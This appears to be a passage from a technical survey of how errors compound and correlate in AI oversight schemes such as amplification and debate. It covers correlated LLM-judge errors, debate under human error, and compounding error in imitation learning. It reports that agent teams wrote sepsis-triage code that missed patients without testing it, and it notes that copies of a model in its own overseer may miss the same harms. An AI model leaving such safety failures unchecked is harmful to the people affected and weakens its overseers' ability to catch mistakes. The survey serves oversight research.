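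Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, without access to the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more similar to a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51.

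Whether the copies fail independently or together matters for approval voting, where one copy has to recognise another copy's bad proposal. It also matters for an overseer that inspects X for harmful behaviour, because the overseer contains copies of X and may miss the same things.

Overlap also limits what a student can gain from its teacher. In 12 pairings of a small teacher with a larger student, the student improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes (the correlation between overlap and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). Of the questions that the teacher got right and a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong, trained students got 42 per cent right. Some of what they learned must therefore have come from the teacher and not just from their own earlier knowledge. In IDA, X may be almost the same model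 as the copies inside its overseer, which leaves less such knowledge to pass on.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more capable the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause is still unclear. The comparisons were correlational and all used multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, and among those with the same developer or base architecture. It notes that some wrong options may be closer to the right answer, which would lead accurate models to choose the same ones.

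Newer models follow the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with trusted labels. They converted the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, ρ was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for answers to questions, showing that adding voters never reduces the uncertainty below a level set by ρ. With ρ at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones.

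GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A vote among the three was wrong 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for a single judge. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong about 1.8 per cent of the time. On a second dataset, the vote was right 68 per cent of the time, while the judges averaged 71 per cent.

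Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different companies (0.42 on average) as between Google's own Gemini models (0.40). Two copies of a Qwen model that differed only in their training seed still had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second to a group was worth only about a tenth of an independent judge. Errors were much less correlated between frontier and small open models (0.07), but the small models were also much less accurate. Adding five of them to six frontier judges raised the vote's accuracy from 90 to 91.5 per cent, still below the 93.3 per cent of the best three-judge group.

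A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

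Using different models can still help when their errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 candidate answers per question from one strong model and compared the majority answer with the one chosen by a group of different models. The group did better on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. An IDA developer could train several versions of X from different base models, but this would multiply the cost of training, and all the versions would still learn from the same H′.

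### Human errors in unknown places

Every copy of H′ imitates the same person, so the copies share that person's habits. Collecting transcripts from several people would reduce individual quirks but not the errors most people make. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can cause systematic errors in this kind of oversight.

Irving asks how debate could tolerate systematic human errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Irving imagines a large question tree that consults people at the bottom and would give safe answers if those people were right, or wrong only at random. Irving then replaces that condition with the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Developers would have to deal with known errors in other ways.

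In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. An extra rule lets Bob choose a set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that set, he can replace the human's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds despite errors on any such set.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can reject 100 answers. If Alice's case that a network is secure depends on how a person reads one log line, Bob rejects that answer and wins. If her case depends on the majority of 1,000 separate readings, Bob can reverse at most 100 of them, so Alice wins if more than 600 support the claim.

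In a comment on the post, Wei Dai doubted that many important claims have arguments like this. Dai compared the human to a device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of the device's answers bear on one particular program, so Bob could reject all of those answers. Alice could then win only by proving the claim without the device.

Dai also asked how to measure ε on questions with no known right answers. Irving suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more time and expertise and comparing the results. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how much error the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

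The limit on Bob also depends on which questions are used to measure ε. People might be right on 99 per cent of the questions they normally receive, but debaters could learn to send them mostly questions from the other 1 per cent. Developers can instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask, but they would then find it harder to be confident that people make few errors. The same problem could arise in IDA if H′ learned to ask kinds of question that X usually gets wrong.

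Bob's choice covers too many questions to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to its saved state every time, so the course of the debate can't influence its choices, and developers can test it on sampled questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out where the human is likely to be wrong before the debate shows which questions matter.

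### When agents check one another's work

Copies can also fail together because each one does only its own part of a task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because even treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test, and nobody else, would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

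With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave.

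Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. In each case, the programmer had to revise its work until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for overall safety didn't reliably help either.

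The main cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sepsis patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. On average across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did, but the difference fell to about 4 points after adjusting for these three behaviours. The link between these behaviours and the results was much weaker in the news task.

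The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the whole system's safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for meeting them. That programmer could edit any file, whereas a reviewer could only approve work or send it back. Making one agent responsible increased testing and repair, while the document seems to have helped separately by making the agents more cautious.

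All five models came from one company, and because of the conflict between goals, the results partly reflect choices rather than mistakes. They still raise a problem for IDA, where each copy of X answers a narrow question. If H′ never asks how the servers and routers interact, taking more votes on the separate answers about servers and routers won't help.

### Combining many results into one assessment

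Shared errors can make a final answer more or less reliable, depending on how the sub-answers are combined. If ten sub-answers must all be right and each is 95 per cent reliable, the final answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right when they fail independently and a 95 per cent chance when they fail together. Under a majority vote, failing together lowers the chance of a right answer. An overseer therefore needs to know how the sub-answers' errors are related, as well as how reliable each sub-answer is.

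Bowkis and colleagues argue that this will be especially hard when AI agents produce most of the evidence that the next system is safe. Adding numbers to their example of ten papers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose all ten papers find that a system is safe, and a reviewer considered safe and unsafe equally likely before reading them. Each paper relies on an assumption that has an 80 per cent chance of being true. If its assumption is true, a paper reports "safe" 80 per cent of the time for a safe system and 40 per cent of the time for an unsafe one. If its assumption is false, it reports "safe" 80 per cent of the time whether or not the system is safe.

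If each paper relies on a different assumption, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.6 per cent. If they all rely on the same one, it is about 17 per cent, and more papers of the same kind would hardly reduce it because they could not show whether the assumption was true. These numbers are illustrative, but the individual papers are equally reliable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether they share an assumption.

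Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared uncertainty: agents with the same weights and training, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that relies on the same methods. Comparing papers two at a time won't find every connection. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the results match, any two of the three observations are independent, but knowing two of them determines the third. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out could become unreliable at once.

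Amplification and debate don't yet have a good way to handle this. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most such methods assume the sub-answers are simple to recombine, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors are related in complicated ways. Engineers sometimes map these relations in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts depend on which others, but they can only draw the connections they know about.

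Another possibility is to use less evidence. An agent could select a few key papers, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a small number of new studies that capture what the larger body of research found. Developers would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People could check a few studies more carefully than hundreds, but a high score would show only that the new studies agree with the old ones, including on any mistake the old ones share.

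## How fast mistakes grow over a long sequence of steps

Copies can fail together because they share a habit or an assumption, and the steps of a single run can fail together because each one starts from the situation the earlier steps created. Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. A small steering mistake takes the car towards the edge of the road. The recordings contain few examples of steering back from there, so the model steers worse than before and the car moves further out. This is an example of drift, in which a mistake puts the imitator in a situation its demonstrator never showed, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

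### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm from drift can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete failure). Let ε be the average chance that the imitator acts differently from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert reaches. The argument has three parts:

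1. Until the imitator first departs from what the expert would do, it is in situations that the expert would have reached. The chance that it departs at some point is therefore at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is εT.
2. After that, its training guarantees nothing. At worst it fails at every remaining step, which costs at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT².

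The table shows what this means when ε is 0.1 per cent. The third column assumes that the chance of departing is the same at every step and that the imitator never recovers.

| Steps | Failed steps if each mistake costs one step | Failed steps if the imitator never recovers | The limit, εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 107 | 250 |

For short runs, the limit is about twice the value in the third column because it also covers an imitator that makes all its mistakes at the start, when they do the most damage.

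In some tasks, one mistake does lead to many more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last prediction. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent in training, it can make about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items instead of 0.1.

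### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first model learns from the recordings.
2. That model performs the task, sometimes with the expert taking some of the actions, and the system stores the situations it reaches.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those situations.
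4. A new model trains on these answers and all the earlier data, and the process returns to the second step.

If the first model drifts towards the edge of the road, the driver now shows how to steer back from there.

Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. We can compare a run in which the expert takes every action with runs in which the model takes the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to all T. Each extra step the model takes adds at most u times the chance that it acts wrongly there, so the total extra cost is at most uεT. With 100 steps, an ε of 0.1 per cent and a u of 3, this is at most 0.3 failed steps, instead of up to 10.

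If a good driver could get the car back into its lane within a few seconds, u is small no matter how long the journey is. If the mistake sends the car off a bridge, no driver can recover, so u may be as large as T and the limit is again εT².

The two bounds also use different error rates. In the first, ε is measured only in situations the expert reaches, while in the second it is measured in those the model reaches, which may be more varied and harder to handle. DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training, and more rounds of training as tasks get longer. In tests by Ross and colleagues, it did better than earlier methods on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition.

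### When length does no harm

For more than a decade, these results suggested that learning from recordings alone was much riskier on long tasks than consulting the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the difference is often smaller. They studied models trained with cross-entropy. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model's score falls short of the expert's by at most

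8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the highest possible score for a whole run, |Π| is the number of candidate models and n is the number of demonstrations. The bound does not include the number of steps, so with a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and a maximum score of 1, the shortfall is at most about 0.015 with 99 per cent confidence, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

Each demonstration tests a model at every step. A model that would depart from the expert somewhere in 1 per cent of runs will disagree with about one demonstration in a hundred, however long they are. After 10,000 demonstrations, it will almost certainly have disagreed with many of them. The older argument starts from the average error per step and multiplies it twice by T, the number of steps, so it leaves out the extra information in a longer demonstration.

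The result depends on three conditions:

- One of the candidate models matches the expert exactly.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If each step has its own parameters, there is more to learn as the task gets longer.
- The score for a whole run has a fixed maximum. If every step earns up to one point, R equals T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length.

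An expert who sometimes acts at random is harder to imitate. If every step earns a score, the number of demonstrations needed to imitate such an expert can grow with the square of the number of steps (T²), even for a method that consults the expert throughout.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot, in runs of 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game, in runs of 50 to 300 steps. The gap between model and expert did not widen as the runs got longer. In simplified tests on generating text, the gap was also largely independent of length, though the results were less clear.

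The first condition is doubtful in IDA. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied models that cannot match their target exactly, such as a weak student learning from a powerful teacher. They measured error as a squared distance between the model's outputs and those it should produce, taken over whole sequences. Even if some candidate model has an error of only ε², ordinary training can select one whose error is around ε²T, where T is the sequence length. If the best candidate's error is 0.0001 and answers are 1,000 tokens long, the selected model's error could be on the order of 0.1.

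Changing the loss can make training more robust, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid error growth in proportion to T. This includes the objectives used by online methods such as DAgger. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth, but extracting it may take an impractical amount of computation. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating the growth for one simple class of models.

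X is in a similar position to the weak student because it has to produce in one call an answer that its overseer reached through many calls. If X cannot represent everything its overseer does, its longer answers may therefore be less faithful copies of the overseer's, even with unlimited training data.

### When actions vary continuously

A model that imitates an expert can often match the expert's choice exactly when it picks between a few moves in a game, but it will almost always be slightly off when it sets a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when actions are continuous, like steering, an imitator's error when it acts by itself can exceed its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

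This can happen even in systems that look safe. In the proof, the effects of any disturbance die away by themselves. The expert behaves smoothly and predictably, and so does the imitator, apart from random noise that doesn't depend on the situation. But the proof uses two systems that the demonstrations don't allow the learner to tell apart. Each has its own expert, and the corrections that keep one system steady make the other unstable. Whatever the learner does to imitate well, small errors grow in at least one of them. If each step made an error 1.2 times as large, an error of a thousandth of a degree would reach about 9 degrees after 50 steps.

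In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned controllers. It produced larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two simple changes can prevent errors from growing exponentially, and that neither requires the expert to watch the learner.

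One way to slow the growth of errors is action chunking, in which the model predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before looking at the situation again. This works when the system settles down without control, because the model has fewer chances to react badly to its own small errors. In a simulated robot task of hanging up a tool, slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate.

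The other change is for systems that need active control. Developers add random noise to the expert's actions while recording. This pushes the expert slightly off course, so the recording includes the expert's corrections. In one simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger, which is one of those methods, could do worse than added noise, partly because a poor early model can reach situations that are not useful to learn from.

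### What counts as a step in amplification

In an amplified system, the closest equivalent of a step is one decision by H′, and the situation is the transcript so far. Suppose H′ is investigating a break-in and asks about a router that the office does not own, and a copy of X gives a confused reply. H would never have asked the question, so H's transcripts contain no example of what to do next, and H′ may base the rest of its answer on that reply.

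IDA limits this kind of drift by keeping transcripts short. The limit on failed decisions is 10,000ε for one sequence of 100 decisions, but only 1,000ε in total for ten separate transcripts of ten decisions each. If ε is 0.1 per cent, those limits are ten failed decisions and one. They cover only drift within a transcript. A wrong answer can still make the answer above it wrong, and whether such errors grow with the depth of the tree depends on N·s, as before.

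X faces a different change, in the questions it receives. Developers can choose the main questions, but the overseer writes the subquestions. H′ may word them strangely or ask about cases the developers never thought of. If X is trained only on the developers' questions, it might answer those well and still be unreliable on those from H′.

One solution is to store the subquestions that H′ generates, have the overseer answer them too, and add them to X's training data. This resembles DAgger in that the current system produces the situations, a slower and supposedly more reliable system determines what to do in them, and the next model learns from both. X's training data then changes as H′ changes how it splits questions.

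DAgger could also help H′. H's own transcripts never show how to continue after a mistake by H′. If H′ starts a transcript and H writes the next decision, as Ortega and colleagues' method would require, H can show how to notice a bad subquestion and ask a better one.

Developers could also add noise by deliberately putting wrong sub-answers into some of H's transcripts and recording how H deals with them. This would give H′ examples of recovering from mistakes without H having to spend time reading unfinished work by H′. However, it would cover only the kinds of mistake that developers thought to insert, and H might fail to notice some of them.

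### Where the comparison with DAgger breaks down

DAgger needs an expert who knows what to do in any situation the learner reaches. For example, a driver can look at a car on the grass verge and say which way to turn the wheel. But X's overseer may be no better than X at answering a strange subquestion. DAgger's bound limits the harm from departing from the expert, so it doesn't help when X accurately copies the overseer's wrong answer.

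The expert in DAgger also stays the same, so DAgger can keep all its earlier data. In IDA, the overseer changes whenever X does. Answers from early rounds may be wrong or needlessly uncertain, and an X trained on answers from every round would learn to imitate a mixture of good and bad overseers. Developers can discard the old answers, but DAgger's guarantee relies on measuring each new model against everything collected so far.

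A car that has drifted can still return to its lane, but a copy of X gives one answer and stops, so only the overseer above it can correct a mistake. A faulty route through a network does little harm, because H′ can check and reject it, but a false report that no route exists may be as harmful as driving off the bridge.

H′ and X choose words from a fixed list, so the theorem about exponential error growth with continuous actions does not directly apply to them. But a copied numerical estimate, like a copied steering angle, is often close without being exact. If the overseer's calculation magnifies small differences, they can grow from one level to the next. Foster and colleagues' result is more encouraging, but it requires a model that can match its expert exactly, which neither H′ nor X is likely to be able to do.

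### Models that read their own mistakes

Language models can become less accurate over a long task even when every step is equally easy, because they read their own earlier output as they go. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a very simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model had a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

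If the chance p of getting a step right never changed, the number of steps at which a model had an even chance of having made no mistake would be

ln 0.5 / ln p

If mistakes at each step are independent, a model that is 99 per cent accurate per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Small improvements in accuracy would therefore allow much longer tasks.

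In practice, accuracy fell as the task went on. When answering without written reasoning, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 per cent per turn to produce that result. The models could look up numbers and add pairs of them almost perfectly when each task was tested separately, so the difficulty came mainly from keeping a running total.

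A wrong total carried over from an earlier turn does not explain the decline either, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers, varying the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Many models were less accurate than at the start even when their history was completely correct, which shows that length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors.

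Imitation is a likely explanation. A model that has learned to continue text in the most plausible way will continue a page of wrong sums as if the writer were bad at sums. This is close to the error that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the expert.

Reasoning models did much better. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training by reward may direct a model more toward correct answers and less toward plausible continuations of the text. The models' context also no longer included their earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

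Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. The longest sums that models with reasoning got right at least 80 per cent of the time were:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

All four models date from 2025, so the table says little about the limits of current ones.

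Other remedies worked less well. Telling a model to check its previous total before each turn helped some models early on, but the checks filled the context and contained mistakes of their own. Taking a majority vote helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, because fewer of its past mistakes were in the context. This works here because the latest total is all the model needs from its history.

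IDA has a similar built-in protection because each copy of X receives a new question with no record of earlier failures, much like the separate calls in the million-step Towers of Hanoi run. H′ is less protected because it reads its own earlier subquestions and the replies to them. Starting without a record of failures also doesn't correct mistakes that X learned in training, since every copy of X has them.

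### Recovery in longer tasks

A wrong answer in the context can also cause harm when the model bases its next answer on it. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, answering without reasoning. The model processed records over 400 steps and kept count of them. It made no counting errors in 20 ordinary runs, a total of 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it.

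When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The reminder came from a program that already knew the answer, so the experiment shows that the model could use a correction but doesn't test whether it could find one. In IDA, H′ would have to get the correction from another copy of X or from a person. Extra text can also make the model lose count, as it did in every run when Serval put irrelevant material before each step.

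Agents on realistic tasks also often fail to recover from errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a stronger model examined runs by Qwen3-8B on two tests of using software tools over many turns. Errors appeared in 79 per cent of the runs on one test and 96 per cent on the other. Qwen3-8B recovered from only about 19 per cent of its wrong steps.

The largest recent study also covers much stronger models. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. The agents worked on software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and every later mistake in the software and computer tasks. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

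That ratio does not show that one mistake caused the next. Some parts of a task are harder than others, so mistakes would cluster there even if they had no effect on each other. The ratio also matters more when mistakes are common. With a ratio of 12, if the error rate rises from 1 to 12 per cent after a mistake, about 1.1 per cent of all steps are wrong in the long run, hardly more than the 1 per cent expected without the rise. If the rate goes from 5 to 60 per cent, about 11 per cent of steps are wrong, more than twice the 5 per cent expected otherwise.

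After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5 per cent of runs, and in 38.5 per cent they never noticed the mistake. Most of the mistakes that started a failure were in reasoning or planning. Invalid actions were more common but usually followed from an earlier error. This is a concern for IDA because H′ does the planning, and a bad plan can make even accurate work by X useless.

Six leading models did poorly when Rahman and colleagues asked them to find the first mistake in a run. The best scores were 26.8 per cent on software tasks and 32.3 per cent on computer tasks. Scout, a much smaller model that they trained on the annotated runs, did better. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts at each task raised the success rate on one test of computer use from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. Developers can therefore train models to find mistakes, at least where people can supply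 the correct labels.

Whether an agent recovered depended on the task and the feedback, not on the software framework. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and other feedback exposed the problem. Agents operating computers more often noticed that something was wrong but had too little feedback to fix it. An overseer choosing between transit designs would get even less feedback, since it might take ten years to learn from the real network that a sub-answer was wrong.

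## What happened when the loop was run for many rounds

In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the only feedback the model gets on a question is the overseer's next answer to it. Further rounds correct the model's mistakes if that answer is usually better than the model's last one, and repeat them if it isn't. Few researchers have run anything close to the whole loop, and the two best-known attempts date from 2018 and 2021.

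### Five tasks with a program as the human

For the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose five problems that a short program could split into parts. The program took the place of H, and the table gives simplified versions of its methods.

| What X has to answer | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Where an item ends up after k identical reshuffles of 64 items, for k up to 63 | Find where it is after half the reshuffles, then repeat from there | 7,000 |
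| The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions | Look up its definition, find the values it depends on and combine them | 6,000 |
| The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern with gaps | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| The label shared by all the points in one branching structure | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
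| The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |

H never made a mistake. The bottom of each question tree was also free of errors, because when H asked for a basic fact, such as whether two points were neighbours, it immediately received the correct answer instead of relying on X.

Training began with problems of size 8 and worked up to size 64. The problems got harder whenever X matched at least 85 per cent of its overseer's answers. Because this threshold measured agreement with the overseer rather than correctness, the researchers didn't need to know the correct answers to decide when to move on.

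X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Its accuracy dropped each time the problems got harder, then recovered. Giving the overseer an average of recent versions of X seemed to make training more stable and barely slowed it down.

New mistakes must have been rare for this to work. Working out where an item is after 32 to 63 reshuffles takes a tree of 31 questions, and normally all of them have to be answered correctly. With new mistakes on 1 per cent of the questions, the final answer would be wrong about 27 per cent of the time. Getting it right 95 per cent of the time would require a rate below about 0.17 per cent. Christiano and colleagues found that the overseer was only slightly less accurate at each depth than X was at the depth below.

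### How later rounds repair a mistake

Suppose X has wrongly learned that 80 × 19 is 1,420. In the next round, the overseer works out 80 × 19 again from 8 × 19, which X answers correctly, and gets 1,520. X trains on the new answer. The correction then moves up the tree one level per round, so the overseer gets 84 × 19 right one round later and 384 × 19 right the round after that.

The earlier model of error growth can describe this. Let eₜ(d) be X's error rate on questions with d levels after round t. If the overseer works out every answer afresh, then

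eₜ₊₁(d) ≈ δ + N·s·eₜ(d − 1)

The right-hand side does not include X's old error rate on the same questions, eₜ(d). After d rounds, the error rate depends on the depth of the question, not on how many rounds developers have run. For a five-level question, the error rate is no higher after a hundred rounds than after five.

The 2018 system met the conditions for this kind of repair. Half of its training problems were of the largest size reached so far, and most of the others were smaller, so X kept training on easy questions. In the reshuffling task, every depth of question was equally common. The system also discarded each answer after X had trained on it about ten times, so answers from earlier, worse overseers soon left the training data.

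A mistake can become permanent when these conditions fail. If developers drop easy questions to save computation, nothing corrects the 1,420, and every answer that depends on it will be wrong. A systematic error in H′ also persists, because working out the answer again produces the same mistake.

Reusing X's answers has a similar effect. Evans and colleagues suggested letting X answer directly when its confidence is high, which saves computation but means that the overseer never reworks a confident mistake. Suppose a share c of X's new training answers come straight from the old X, and the overseer works out the rest. The error rate then follows

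eₜ₊₁(d) ≈ δ + c·eₜ(d) + (1 − c)·N·s·eₜ(d − 1)

and settles at

e(d) ≈ δ/(1 − c) + N·s·e(d − 1)

This is the original formula with δ divided by 1 − c. If X reuses half of its answers, the error rate is twice as high at every level, and if it reuses 90 per cent, the error rate is ten times as high. If it reuses all of them, old mistakes never disappear and each round adds δ more. The calculation leaves out the filtering of random errors during training that Möhn observed after injecting failures into the 2018 code.

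### Summaries of whole books

The 2018 experiments could not show how people's judgements would affect the loop. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues came closer to showing this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where they trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. This usually took four levels. At each step, the model also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book.

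People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and reinforcement learning trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a set of other summaries, usually written by a model, at higher levels. Reading a whole book and summarising it took more than 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

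For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model had 175 billion parameters. More than 5 per cent of its summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. On average, its summaries were still much worse than those written by people. At this size, models trained by reward did significantly better than those trained only by imitation.

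The summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The excerpt given to the model was too short to make this clear, and the model's summary described a marriage proposal. Someone judging the summary at the next level would find the proposal in the lower-level summaries they were given and have no reason to doubt it.

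Some omissions occurred without a mistake at any single step. For example, a growing resentment between two characters might appear only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the book summary would leave it out. Wu and colleagues considered letting the judges consult the original text, which might have exposed some of these problems, but left this for later work.

### Training on the model's own summaries

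Each round of training changed the summaries that the model would later have to summarise, so at higher levels it was always working from text unlike its training text. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much harm this did. They did find that more training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up, so here too, correcting errors at a lower level could improve the output above it.

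Training on the higher levels was less successful. A model trained only on the first group of passages and on combining their summaries handled whole books about as well as models trained on every part of the tree. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse at every level than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for this drop. The judges agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so their feedback was probably less reliable at higher levels. Also, only about a third of the training tasks came from the lowest level, although that level accounts for about nine tenths of the tasks in summarising a book. Neither problem clearly explains why a later model did worse at every level, and the researchers could not rule out a bug or chance.

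This experiment resembled amplification more than the full loop. A program did all the splitting, and Wu and colleagues never trained a model to summarise a book in a single call. The results therefore show how errors can pass up a tree of summaries, but not what happens when X is trained to do the work of the whole tree.

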